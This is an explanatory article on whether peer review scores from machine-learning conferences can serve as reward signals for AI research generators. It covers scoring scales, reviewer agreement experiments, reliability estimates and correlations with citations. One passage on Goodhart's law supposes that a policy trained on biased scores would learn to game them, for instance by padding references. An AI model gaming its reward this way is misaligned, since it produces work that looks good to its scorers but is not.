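# Peer review scores as a reward signal for AI-generated research

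## How papers are scored and how a score becomes a reward

In peer review, researchers judge each other's work before a journal or conference publishes it. Machine learning reviewers write comments and give scores. The most important score is the overall rating, a single number that sums up the reviewer's recommendation. Some developers of AI systems that write papers or propose research ideas now use these ratings, or a model's predictions of them, as a reward signal, which is the number that a training or selection procedure tries to increase.

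They do so because most research can't be checked automatically. A proof checker can verify a formal proof, and a unit test can compare a program's output with the right answer. A few research problems can be checked in a similar way. In *AlphaResearch*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2025) set an AI agent to problems such as packing circles, where a program can verify that a proposed packing obeys the constraints and then measure how good it is. For an ordinary paper, software can confirm that the code runs, but not that the experiment tests the hypothesis or that the result matters. Asking a general-purpose language model to judge the paper does not obviously help. Yu and colleagues point out that little training data is explicitly labeled for novelty, so such models may rely on superficial cues.

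Peer review produces large numbers of labels of roughly the missing kind. The International Conference on Learning Representations, ICLR (2026), counted 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers in its retrospective on that year's round. The reviewers work in the field, and ICLR publishes their reviews online. Calling these labels expert needs some qualification, though, because some reviewers use large language models. In a 2026 experiment, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) banned some reviewers from using the models and allowed others limited use. Dudík reports in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) that 22.5% of respondents under the ban said in a survey afterwards that they had used one anyway. The choice of policy had almost no effect on scores, which is reassuring about the average score, but any particular score may still record a model's judgement rather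 than the reviewer's.

### One paper's route through a conference

Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, which review full-length papers. Rao, Payan and colleagues note in *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) that these conferences typically rank as high as journals or higher. The largest in machine learning are ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems).

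The calendar ICLR set for 2026 is typical. Authors submitted the full paper anonymously by 24 September 2025. Reviewers spent a week bidding on papers, then had from 10 October to 1 November to read and score their assigned papers. Authors saw the reviews on 11 November. Until 3 December they could answer criticisms and revise the paper, and reviewers could change their scores. (NeurIPS lets authors reply but not revise.) Reviewers then had another week to discuss the paper with the area chair, the senior reviewer who weighs its reviews and recommends acceptance or rejection. A paper normally has three to five reviews. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) found that about two thirds of ICLR papers in 2024 and 2025 had exactly four.

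After authors replied to their reviews at ICLR 2025, about 75% of scores stayed the same, 23% rose and 1% fell, which raised the average paper's score from 4.78 to 5.15. The most common change was from 5 to 6, which straddles the border between rejection and acceptance. The reviewer's own first score and the other reviewers' scores were the best predictors of a change, and disagreement between reviewers shrank by 9–10% over the two years. Final scores are therefore partly negotiated, so first-round scores are better for anyone who wants to treat four scores as four independent measurements. The public pages show only the latest scores, so Kargaran and colleagues had to save the earlier ones themselves as the reviews came out.

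Area chairs do not simply average. NeurIPS asks them not to "focus too much on the scores", and one who wants to overrule unanimous reviewers should write a justification as thorough as a full review. ICLR likewise describes the scores as "not the only metric". In practice the mean score carries a lot of weight, and Yang, Wei and Pei (2025), in *Paper Copilot*, tried to measure how much. They grouped ICLR papers by mean score and looked at how the papers in each group divided between rejection and three grades of acceptance (poster, spotlight and oral). Their measure for a group *b* is the entropy

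$$H_b = -\sum_s p_{b,s}\,\log p_{b,s}$$

where $p_{b,s}$ is the share of the group that met fate *s*. It is zero when every paper with a given mean score met the same fate. The average over groups tended to rise as submissions grew from 490 in 2017 to 11,672 in 2025, and then in 2025 it dropped well below the trend. Yang and colleagues read the drop as area chairs leaning harder on the mean under a heavy load. That is plausible, though one year off the trend is thin evidence.

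The 2026 round was also irregular because someone scraped and released the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs during the discussion period. Reports of threats and attempted collusion followed. ICLR froze the discussion, reset every score to its value before the authors' replies, and gave each paper a new area chair. A dataset that pools ICLR scores from 2024 to 2026 therefore mixes post-discussion scores from the first two years with pre-discussion scores from 2026.

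### What the numbers on the form mean

*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) includes the scale that reviewers used at NeurIPS 2014, where Cortes and Lawrence were programme chairs.

| Rating | Verdict on the paper | What the reviewer would do |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | "a seminal paper for the ages"; top 5% of accepted papers | consider never reviewing for NeurIPS again after a rejection |
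| 9 | "an excellent paper, a strong accept"; top 15% | fight to get it in |
| 8 | "a very good paper, a clear accept"; top 50% | vote and argue to get it in |
| 7 | "Good paper, accept" | vote for it, without being upset by a rejection |
| 6 | "Marginally above the acceptance threshold" | lean towards accepting; leaving it out is "no great loss" |
| 5 | "Marginally below the acceptance threshold" | lean towards rejecting; having it in is "not that bad" |
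| 4 | "An OK paper, but not good enough" | vote against it, without being upset by an acceptance |
| 3 | "A clear rejection" | vote and argue against it |
| 2 | "A strong rejection"; surprising that anyone submitted it | fight to keep it out |
| 1 | "Trivial or wrong or known" | consider never reviewing for NeurIPS again after an acceptance |

This scale mixes several things. The top three grades rank the paper among accepted papers, although the same instructions called for "absolute judgments". The right-hand column reflects the reviewer's temperament as much as the paper, because two reviewers who agree on every flaw can still differ in how hard they would argue for accepting or rejecting it.

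The 2026 NeurIPS review form has a six-point overall rating, with definitions that mostly describe the paper. A 6 is a technically flawless paper with "groundbreaking impact", and a 5 is a solid one with high potential value for at least one sub-area. A 4 is a solid paper where the reasons to accept narrowly outweigh the reasons to reject, and a 3 is one where they narrowly fall short. Reviewers are meant to use both ratings sparingly. A 2 is for a paper with, for instance, technical flaws or weak evaluation, and a 1 is for one with well-known results or unaddressed ethical problems. Reviewers also give four criterion scores, from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent), for quality, clarity, significance and originality. Quality roughly means whether the work is technically sound and the evidence supports the claims. The form has no rule for combining the criterion scores into the overall rating, so each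 reviewer decides privately how to weigh them.

The same score can mean different things at different conferences and in different years. ICML also used a scale of 1 to 6 in 2026, but unlike NeurIPS, it lists very poor writing among the grounds for a 1 or a 2. ICLR allowed the ratings 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10 in 2024 and 2025, then switched to 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. These details matter when scores are averaged. On the older ICLR scale, raising a rating by one grade added one point from 5 to 6 but two points from 6 to 8. The border between rejection and acceptance lay between 5 and 6 on that scale, and the nearest equivalent on the new one is between 4 and 6.

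### What OpenReview publishes

All three conferences run their reviewing on the website OpenReview, but they differ in how much they make public. Rao and colleagues distinguish closed, partially open and fully open reviewing, and reviewers stay anonymous in all three. Under a closed policy, only the paper's authors, reviewers and area chairs see the reviews. ICML worked this way until 2025. NeurIPS is partially open. The public can read the reviews of accepted papers, and a rejected paper's authors may release its reviews. ICML followed the same rule in 2026. ICLR is fully open and publishes all manuscripts with their reviews, including rejected ones.

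This difference matters a lot for training a model. NeurIPS data consist of accepted papers plus whichever rejected ones the authors volunteered, so they show little of what earns a low score. ICLR data include both accepted and rejected papers. They are also easy to collect and reuse: Kargaran and colleagues gathered over 19,000 papers and 74,000 reviews from just two years through OpenReview's API, and the licence (CC BY 4.0) permits reuse. Automated reviewers are therefore often trained on ICLR data, but such models learn the habits of one conference in one field. *Nature* announced in June 2025 that it would also release reviews, though only for the papers it publishes.

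### From a score to a reward

The most direct way to get a reward is to have people score the AI system's output, but this is slow. ICLR scheduled seven weeks between submission and the first reviews, while a training run can need thousands of scores, each within seconds. Human scoring is therefore better suited to testing a finished system than to training one.

The usual substitute is a reward model, which is trained to predict human judgements so that its output can be used in their place. Yu and colleagues built one by fine-tuning a small open model on 24,445 ICLR records from 2017 to 2024. It predicted a paper's average overall rating from the abstract alone, so its input did not include the methods or the results. They counted a predicted rating above 5.5 as positive. On 100 papers from ICLR 2025, the model put 72% on the correct side of that line, compared with 65% for human annotators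 with reviewing experience and 53% for GPT-5. With only 100 papers, the standard error is about 4.5 percentage points, so the model's lead over the humans could be due to chance, but its lead over GPT-5 is less likely to be.

A developer can also train a model to predict the final decision instead of the ratings. *PaperScorer* (2026) trains models to estimate a paper's probability of acceptance from its text or from images of its pages. A decision reflects the area chair's judgement, which a mean rating leaves out, but it doesn't record how far above or below the acceptance threshold a paper fell. *PaperScorer* offers the probability as a starting estimate for literature search and automated reviewing, and warns against reading it as a universal measure of scientific value. It is still technically possible for others to use it as a reward.

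There are different ways to optimize against a score. Best-of-n selection does not change the AI system. The system produces n candidates, the scorer marks them, and only the highest-scoring one is kept. Yu and colleagues did something similar, with an agent that discarded any idea with a predicted rating of 5.5 or less before writing and running a program for it. In one test, the filter saved a good deal of wasted work by discarding 108 ideas that failed to execute, but it also discarded 43 that ran successfully.

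Training changes the system itself. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained (called the policy) produces an output, receives a reward for it, and undergoes a small adjustment that makes highly rewarded outputs more likely in future. *TIGER* (2026) uses a common version, group relative policy optimisation, to train a generator of research ideas. Its reward model imitates the taste of one particular researcher and not a panel of reviewers, but the machinery is the same. For each request the policy writes a group of K ideas, and each idea *j* gets a reward $r_j$. In the standard form of the method, the procedure then works out how far each reward stands above or below the rest of its group:

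$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}{\mathrm{sd}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}$$

Ideas with a positive $A_j$ become more likely, and those with a negative $A_j$ become less likely. Adding a constant to every reward has no effect, so the reward model needs to be good at ranking several ideas that the same policy wrote for the same request. Those ideas probably resemble each other more than a strong ICLR paper resembles a weak one. An accuracy measured across a whole conference, like the 72% above, may therefore overstate how well the reward model ranks them.

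In preference training, a person or a reward model picks the better of two outputs, and training raises the probability of that output relative to the other. The outputs don't need numerical scores. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?*, a survey by Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), reports that CycleResearcher, which writes papers for a simulated reviewer to score, was trained with a method of this family. Comparisons can also provide the reward for reinforcement learning. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trains idea generators with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters against a 4-billion-parameter judge that compares the potential impact of ideas, so a reward model can be much smaller than the model it helps train.

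All of these methods run into Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. How badly depends on the kind of error in the review scores. Random error comes from the particular reviewers a paper happened to draw, and it averages out over many reviews. NeurIPS has twice measured it by sending a sample of papers to two separate committees. More reviews do not remove shared bias, which is a preference unrelated to research quality that most reviewers hold. In an extreme example from Cortes and Lawrence, every committee chooses papers by the number of references they include, so the committees agree with each other but are still wrong. A policy trained on their scores would learn to add references.

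## How far independent reviewers agree on the same paper

A conference can measure how much its scores depend on the choice of reviewers by having two separate groups review the same papers. NeurIPS did this with about a tenth of its submissions in 2014 and again in 2021. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, calls these the only direct measurements of how often a different set of reviewers would change a decision. Such experiments take a lot of work, and the 2021 one added about 10% to the workload of a conference with more than 9,000 submissions.

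### Two committees in 2014

In 2014, Cortes and Lawrence picked 170 of the 1,678 NeurIPS submissions for two committees to review separately. They divided the reviewers between the committees at random and allocated area chairs so that both had the necessary expertise. Four papers dropped out, and Lawrence gives the decisions on the other 166 in his 2024 talk, *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment*.

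| | Committee 2 accepted | Committee 2 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 1 accepted | 22 | 21 |
| Committee 1 rejected | 22 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 25.9%. Before reviewing began, Cortes had forecast 25% and Lawrence 20%, according to the notes for the talk. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would have disagreed on 37.5%, so the real committees agreed more often than chance would predict, though not by a wide margin. The estimate is rough because there were so few papers, and Huang puts its 95% confidence interval at 19% to 33%.

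The split rate makes the process look better than it is, because two committees that reject most papers will agree on many of them by chance. The share of accepted papers that the other committee had rejected drew more attention. Price (2014), in *The NIPS Experiment* (NIPS was then the conference's name), estimated this share at 57%, with a 95% interval of 40% to 75%. John Langford, in a post for Communications of the ACM, called it the "arbitrariness" of the process and put it at about 60%. Price worked from the number of split decisions and assumed that each committee met its target of accepting 22.5% of papers, or 37 to 38. They actually accepted 43 and 44, so the share was 49%. A rough calculation from the table gives a 95% interval of about 37% to 62%. The data therefore fit the popular summary that half the accepted papers would change, but the true figure could easily be 40% or 60%.

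### The repeat in 2021

Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues ran a larger version when they chaired the programme, and describe it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). They assigned each selected paper two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, then divided them at random between two copies of the paper. The committees did not know that a second copy existed. Authors learned of it just before they saw the reviews, and were told to answer each set independently.

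| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers compared | 166 | 882 |
| Split decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Split decisions if both committees chose at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |
| Correlation between the committees' mean scores | 0.55 | 0.575 before discussion, 0.586 after |

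The results are very similar, even though submissions had grown more than fivefold in between. The comparison doesn't support many researchers' complaint that this growth was making reviewing more random.

The 23.0% rate of split decisions depends somewhat on what counts as agreement. The 882 papers include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews, and these could not produce a split decision. Huang calculates that the rate is 26.6% without them. Area chairs could also mark a decision as one that might reasonably move up or down a grade. If a marked decision counts as agreeing with the adjacent grade, the rate falls to 16.0%.

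Authors may also have slightly distorted the final decisions. Some told the chairs they would reply in detail only to the reviews of the copy with the higher scores, and for 50 papers the authors commented on that copy alone. This doesn't affect the correlation of 0.575, which uses the scores reviewers gave before any reply.

Discussion and replies barely raised that correlation. Kargaran and colleagues found that reviewers of the same ICLR paper move closer together after the authors reply, but a committee can converge without getting closer to what another committee would have concluded. In 24 cases in 2021, each committee was unanimous, but the two reached opposite decisions on whether to accept the paper.

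Beygelzimer and colleagues also showed area chairs the other committee's reviews of the 203 papers on which the two committees had reached different decisions, and received comments on 99 of them. In 48% of responses, the chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45% the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7% the chair thought the other committee was right. The chairs who replied may have been more conscientious than most.

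Their comments described three situations. Some committees had felt more generous about a borderline paper. Others disagreed about how valuable a contribution was or how serious its limitations were. In the remaining cases, one committee had found a significant problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof, a flaw in the method or closely related earlier work. If one reviewer out of four finds a fatal error, the low score looks like an outlier, and averaging the scores into a reward dilutes the most informative review.

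### How much one review tells

Some reviewers are harsher than others, and NeurIPS has tried to correct for this since at least 2002. *Reviewer Calibration for NIPS* (2014) describes the model that the chairs used in 2014. It splits the score that reviewer *j* gives to paper *i* into three parts:

$$y_{ij} = f_i + b_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

The first part, $f_i$, is the quality that all reviewers see in the paper. The reviewer's offset, $b_j$, is positive for someone who is generous to every paper and negative for someone harsh. The last part, $\varepsilon_{ij}$, is this reviewer's individual opinion of this paper. In the model, all three are independent draws from normal distributions, so their variances add up to the variance of a score.

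A typical reviewer read only about four papers, which is little evidence for estimating their personal offset, meaning how harshly or leniently they score. Four low scores could come from a harsh reviewer or from four weak papers. The model therefore compares each score with those that other reviewers gave the same papers, assumes that offsets cluster around zero, and subtracts its estimate of the reviewer's offset. Area chairs saw the corrected score next to the original one. The chairs also used the model to simulate 1,000 sets of corrected scores, and estimated each paper's probability of acceptance as the share of simulations in which it scored high enough to be accepted.

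Lawrence gives the variances fitted to the 2014 reviews as 1.28 for common quality, 0.24 for reviewer offsets and 1.27 for individual opinion. Common quality accounts for 46% of the variance in a raw score. Offsets account for 9%, so correcting for harsh and generous reviewers can't help much. Removing offsets completely raises common quality's share to 50%, which is the basis for saying that review scores are half subjective.

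The remaining disagreement shrinks when several reviews are averaged. Suppose a single review has reliability *r*, meaning that a share *r* of the variance in scores comes from what all reviewers see in the paper. In the average of *k* independent reviews, the variance from other sources falls to $(1-r)/k$, so the reliability of the average is

$$R_k = \frac{r}{r + (1-r)/k} = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

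This is the Spearman-Brown formula. The correlation between two committees' mean scores estimates $R_k$, so the formula can also be inverted to estimate the reliability of one review from the NeurIPS experiments.

The following calculation is not from either experiment. If each committee in 2021 had three reviewers, the correlation of 0.575 implies that *r* is about 0.31, and an average with a reliability of 0.9 would take about 20 reviews. Huang thinks four reviews per paper were usual that year, based on a collection that mostly covers accepted papers. In that case, *r* is about 0.25, and a reliability of 0.9 would take about 27 reviews. A reliability of 0.8 would take about 9 reviews on the first assumption and 12 on the second, while conferences normally get three to five per paper.

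The 2014 figures are harder to reconcile. Lawrence cites the correlation between the two committees, roughly 50%, as support for the model's estimate that scores are half subjective. But that estimate describes one review, whereas the correlation is between averages of several. For averages of three reviews with the offsets removed, the fitted variances predict a correlation of

$$\frac{1.28}{1.28 + 1.27/3} \approx 0.75$$

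The observed correlation was 0.55, which implies a single-review reliability of only about 0.29. Huang fitted a similar model to ICLR scores and also found that it predicted more agreement than the 2021 experiment had measured, at least with four reviewers per committee. Huang suggests that reviewers converge during discussion, which inflates the model's estimate of how much they agree about quality. It is unclear whether this also happened in the 2014 fit. The comparison between separate committees gives a safer estimate, because discussion within one committee can't make it agree with the other.

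Reliability also depends on the pool of papers, because it measures how much the papers differ relative to the noise in their scores. Suppose an AI system's candidate papers for a single request had half the standard deviation in quality of conference submissions, and reviewers were just as noisy. A single-review reliability of 0.31 would then fall to about 0.10. Human scores that separate conference papers tolerably well could be nearly useless for choosing between one system's candidates.

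### Estimates from ICLR

There has been no third experiment, but ICLR's public scores allow indirect estimates. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) analysed 8,655 papers from ICLR 2025 and found a reliability of 0.327 for one reviewer and 0.663 for the average of about four. A perfect predictor of the quality reviewers agree on would therefore correlate with those averages at about 0.81, the square root of 0.663. A reward model should be judged against this ceiling. The ceiling rose to 0.95 on a test set that the study deliberately spread across the whole range of scores, so correlations from different sets of papers are not directly comparable.

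Those were final scores, which are partly negotiated, so they may overstate how far independent reviewers agree. The same caution applies to Huang's model, which attributes about 38% of the variance in ICLR 2021 scores to paper quality.

| Data | Reliability of one review | Reviews needed for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2014, fitted variances, raw scores | 0.46 | 11 |
| NeurIPS 2014, two committees of three | 0.29 | 22 |
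| NeurIPS 2021, two committees of three | 0.31 | 20 |
| NeurIPS 2021, two committees of four | 0.25 | 27 |
| ICLR 2021, fitted model, final scores | 0.38 | 15 |
| ICLR 2025, final scores | 0.33 | 19 |

The last column applies the Spearman-Brown formula to each estimate. The formula assumes that extra reviewers would be as good as the existing ones, which is optimistic. ICLR reviewers bid for papers they know something about, and *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) points out that experts tend to disagree less. Scores from reviewers chosen without bidding would therefore probably be noisier.

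Reward models often learn from comparisons between papers, so it matters how often reviewers agree on which of two papers is better. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) measured this in reviews from a range of recent AI conferences. When one reviewer's scores put one paper above another, a different reviewer's scores gave the same order 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This fits the estimates above well, since normally distributed scores with a single-review reliability of 0.31 would give about 60%.

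Small disagreements between reviewers can also decide whether a paper is accepted. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) modelled acceptance at ICLR 2026 by ranking papers on their mean rating and accepting the top 29%. About 30% of decisions would have flipped if one randomly chosen reviewer had moved a rating by a single grade. A predictor trained on decisions therefore receives many labels that a slightly different rating from one reviewer would have reversed.

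Huang estimated how often two full ICLR committees would have reached different decisions on the same paper by simulating pairs of committees from each year's scores. With the number of reviewers that papers actually had, the disagreement rate was 20–25% for 2017 to 2025, with no robust trend over time. With the number of reviewers fixed at two, the rate rose by about 0.6 percentage points a year, but roughly two thirds of this rise came from authors withdrawing more weak papers, which left a larger share of difficult decisions. The analysis is exploratory, and the simulated committees probably agreed somewhat too often. Making the area chair's decision partly random raised the simulated rate for 2021 from 21.9% to 25.7%, close to the 26.6% that NeurIPS measured among papers with decisions.

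There is less evidence about papers written by AI systems. *FARS* (2026), which describes a fully automated research system, reports on 95 of the system's papers that had at least two human reviews. The highest and lowest ratings were identical for 28.4% of the papers and one grade apart for another 47.4%. The reviewers were volunteers, and *FARS* describes the spread as in line with ordinary peer review. That doesn't establish that their scores were as reliable as those from ordinary peer review, because if the papers were all of similar quality, reviewers could give them similar ratings without being able to tell which were better.

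### Other fields and the authors themselves

Reviewers in other fields also show low agreement. *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions* (Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2022) lists studies since 1991 that found low agreement, including a 2010 meta-analysis of journal reviewing by Bornmann and colleagues and research on grant reviewing by Pier and colleagues. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) describes agreement on grant proposals as typically modest whatever the discipline, funding scheme or country, and substantially lower than agreement on journal articles. Panel discussions reduce the disagreement but rarely remove it. The paper's literature review attributes the disagreement mainly to the many different qualities a grant proposal can have, not to incompetent reviewers.

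A survey by Rastogi and colleagues supports that explanation. Soon after the NeurIPS 2021 submission deadline, they asked authors how likely each of their papers was to be accepted. The median answer was 70%, although the question included NeurIPS's recent acceptance rate of about 21%. Predictions up to 35% were fairly accurate. Higher predictions did not correlate with acceptance, so a paper given a 90% chance by its author was no more likely to be accepted than one given 50%.

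They also asked people with several submissions to rank them by scientific contribution. Rankings avoid the problem of general overconfidence, because an author who overrates every paper can still rank them correctly. When one of an author's papers was accepted and another was rejected, the author had ranked the rejected one higher about a third of the time. Co-authors who ranked the same joint papers also disagreed with each other about a third of the time, compared with about half for random rankings, which suggests that reviewers' mistakes weren't the only reason authors and reviewers disagreed.

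Co-authors know their papers far better than any reviewer and have had months to think about them. If they still disagree this often, more careful reviewing would probably remove only part of the disagreement between reviewers. The comparison is limited because authors may favour the papers they worked on most, and the survey received only 35.5% of the possible rankings.

### Agreement on the wrong answer

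Some disagreement is useful. *Quick comments on the NIPS experiment* (2014) argues that papers have different merits that appeal to different people, and that a disagreement rate of zero would be a clear sign of groupthink. Price gives the example of hiding authors' names, which probably makes reviewing better but less consistent. It weakens the bias towards established researchers, and that bias helps reviewers agree.

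The variance model defines $f_i$ as a paper's objective quality, but $f_i$ can only be estimated from what reviewers' scores have in common. If most reviewers like famous authors or long lists of experiments, that preference becomes part of $f_i$ and raises the measured reliability. Twenty reviews would give a good estimate of what a typical reviewer thinks of a paper, but that estimate would still include the prejudices reviewers share.

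Language models can agree with each other without scoring papers accurately. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on 60 ICLR papers, AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but at only 0.15 with human scores. *APRES* (2026), which describes an AI system for revising and evaluating papers, reports a version of the NeurIPS experiment with language models as the committees. Many pairs of models disagreed less often than the human committees had, especially when both models came from the same family, though some pairs from different families did worse than a random baseline. A developer who chose a scorer only for its consistency would therefore often choose models over people, even if the models' scores were wrong.

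Cortes and Lawrence make the same point about human committees with the example of reviewers who agree perfectly because they all count references. Lawrence concludes that "inconsistent errors are better than consistent errors". A good paper that one committee rejects through bad luck can be accepted by the next, but not if every committee has the same mistaken preference.

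## Whether scores rank good papers or only screen out weak ones

Cortes and Lawrence revisited the 2014 NeurIPS papers seven years later and concluded that reviewing had been "good for identifying poor papers, but poor for identifying good papers". If that is right, an AI system can learn something from the difference between a 3 and a 6 but little from the difference between a 6 and an 8. Rewarding it for ever higher scores would then mostly reward luck or a match with reviewers' shared tastes.

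### Citations of the 2014 papers

Cortes and Lawrence correlated the logarithm of each paper's citation count with its average rating, after correcting the ratings for harsh and generous reviewers. They found no detectable relationship among the 414 accepted papers, where the correlation was 0.05 with a standard error of 0.05. Of the 1,264 rejected papers, they traced 680, most of which had appeared in other conferences or journals, and the correlation among these was 0.22. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

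The gap between 0.05 and 0.22 looks like direct evidence of a threshold, but range restriction explains part of it. A correlation shrinks when the sample covers only a narrow band of scores, even if each extra point means just as much as before. Suppose the correlation across all submissions is $\rho$, and the scores in one group have a standard deviation *u* times that of the whole pool. If the relationship is equally strong everywhere, the correlation within the group is

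$$r_{\text{group}} = \frac{u\rho}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2+u^2\rho^2}}$$

NeurIPS accepted about a quarter of submissions. If scores are normally distributed and the top quarter get in, *u* is about 0.49 for accepted papers and 0.73 for rejected ones. A correlation of 0.22 among the rejected papers then implies about 0.30 across all submissions and 0.15 among the accepted papers. The observed 0.05 is lower, but only by about 1.8 standard errors, allowing for the uncertainty in both correlations. The 2014 data therefore weakly support the threshold claim but do not establish it.

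### Stricter selection in 2021

The 2021 NeurIPS experiment, in which two committees reviewed the same 882 papers, gives evidence that doesn't depend on citations. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked how well the committees would have agreed if the conference had been more or less selective. One committee picked 29 papers for talks or spotlights, the two highest grades of acceptance, and the other picked 25. Only three papers were picked by both. If the conference had accepted only papers picked for talks or spotlights, the other committee would have rejected 88.8% of the accepted papers. Random choice at the same acceptance rate would give 96.9%, so the committees improved on chance by only 8%. At the actual acceptance threshold, they improved on it by 35%.

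Some decline is inevitable, because small errors in the scores matter more when a committee selects only the very top papers. The last column of the table shows the decline expected if the committees' mean scores are normally distributed with the correlation of 0.586 measured after discussion, each committee accepts its highest-scoring papers, and reviewers judge every part of the range equally well.

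| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Accepted papers the other committee turns down | Improvement on chance | Improvement expected from noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talks and spotlights only | 3.1% | 88.8% | 8% | 23% |
| All except posters that area chairs would consider dropping | 16.0% | 63.2% | 25% | 34% |
| Actual decisions | 22.7% | 50.6% | 35% | 37% |
| Also rejected papers that area chairs would consider accepting | 34.4% | 42.7% | 35% | 39% |

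The simple model fits the decisions well and accounts for about half of the fall from 35% to 8%. The rest of the fall suggests that committees are worse at telling the best papers apart than at deciding which papers to accept. But the top row is based on very few papers. The model predicts about seven shared papers, while the actual number was three, and three or fewer would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Beygelzimer and colleagues also point out that the chairs chose talks and spotlights partly for their interest to a broad audience, which is a more subjective judgement than a score.

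### Later studies of citations

Acceptance itself attracts citations, which also complicates comparisons between accepted and rejected papers. In *An Open Review of OpenReview*, Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues (2020) found a rank correlation of 0.46 between mean score and citations per day for all papers submitted to ICLR 2020. It dropped to 0.17 among papers accepted as posters and 0.22 among rejected or withdrawn ones. They attribute most of the overall correlation to the publicity that accepted papers receive. The narrower range of scores within each group would also lower the correlations, but only to roughly 0.25 among accepted papers and 0.35 among rejected ones, so publicity probably explains some of the remaining drop. The correlations were close to zero for spotlights (107 papers) and talks (48 papers), but samples this small could easily miss a weak relationship.

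Larger samples of accepted papers show a weak but probably nonzero correlation between review scores and citations. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues, 2025) correlated mean ratings with the logarithm of citations per month, excluding uncited papers. The correlation was between 0.12 and 0.19 at ICLR in every year from 2018 to 2023, and about 0.09 to 0.10 at NeurIPS from 2021 to 2023. Topic popularity may hide a stronger relationship, since a mediocre paper in a fashionable field can collect more citations than an excellent one in a small field. When Hoepner and colleagues split the ICLR 2023 papers by field, the correlation rose in some fields and disappeared in others.

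*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* reports the best result for reviewers. For 126 papers from ICLR 2025, their scores correlated with citations at 0.57 overall, 0.43 among accepted papers and 0.41 among rejected ones, which suggests that reviewers rank good papers about as well as weak ones. However, the papers come from the study's deliberately spread-out test set. If the 126 were as spread out as that whole set, the overall correlation would be only about 0.35 in the ordinary pool of submissions. The correlation among accepted papers is also based on only 74 papers, and its 95% interval is roughly 0.22 to 0.60.

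| Conference | Papers | All | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2014 | 1,094 | – | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| ICLR 2020 | 2,560 | 0.46 | 0.17 (posters only) | 0.22 |
| ICLR 2018–2023 | 4,920 | – | 0.12–0.19 | – |
| NeurIPS 2021–2023 | 7,801 | – | 0.09–0.10 | – |
| ICLR 2025, spread sample | 126 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.41 |

The same study shows that the correlation between human scores and citations can depend heavily on the citation database. An earlier version of the analysis used another database and found a correlation of only 0.19. That database listed 57% of the papers as uncited, while the newer data, cut off at the same date, listed 8%. A weak correlation can therefore result from incomplete citation counts, especially for recent papers.

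Reviewers' scores help predict which rejected papers will be cited more. In *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, Wang (2026) compared ways ICLR could have filled a few extra places from 10,625 submissions that it rejected between 2017 and 2024. With extra places equal to 10% of the papers accepted each year, choosing the rejected papers with the highest mean scores beat a lottery by 6.6 percentile points in citations over two years. With extra places equal to 1%, the advantage was 10.7 points. Wang could not find citation records for about 30% of the rejected papers, so the estimates exclude them.

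Wang also tested whether one enthusiastic reviewer's rating predicts citations beyond what the mean score predicts. In 698 pairs of rejected papers with the same mean score, year and number of reviewers, one paper had a rating high enough for acceptance and the other did not. Citations differed by only 0.2 percentile points between the two groups. This supports using the mean rating rather than the highest as the reward, at least when the goal is average citations. It is weak evidence about rare breakthroughs, which are the main reason to listen to a lone enthusiast.

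Differences in authors' fame complicate all of these comparisons. Su, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, reduced that problem by comparing papers by the same author at ICML 2023. Among authors with several accepted papers, the highest-scored paper averaged 25.6 citations and the lowest-scored one 17.6. Among authors with several rejected papers, the averages were 10.0 and 9.2. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the difference was larger among accepted papers, while the threshold claim predicts it would be smaller there. One paper with 979 citations, which had a lower score than its authors' other submissions, contributed about 3.5 citations to the average of 17.6.

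Authors' rankings of their own papers predicted citations better than review scores did. Accepted papers that their authors ranked first averaged 27.4 citations, against 13.8 for those ranked last. The ratio was also about two to one for rejected papers. Authors may promote their favourites, but the result held after correcting for self-citations. Some of what makes a paper influential therefore seems knowable at submission, and review scores miss much of it.

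Review scores do worse against a different measure of influence. Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, measured how far the research that followed an ICLR paper differed from the research it had built on. Among 8,586 accepted papers, this measure had a correlation of −0.003 with the mean review score, and its averages for accepted and rejected papers were almost identical. By this measure, review does not even screen out weak papers. But some celebrated papers that extended existing lines of research have low values, so the measure reflects change of direction rather than quality in general. In the same data, narrowly rejected papers had a median of about 9 citations and clearly rejected ones about 5.

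### Grants and journals

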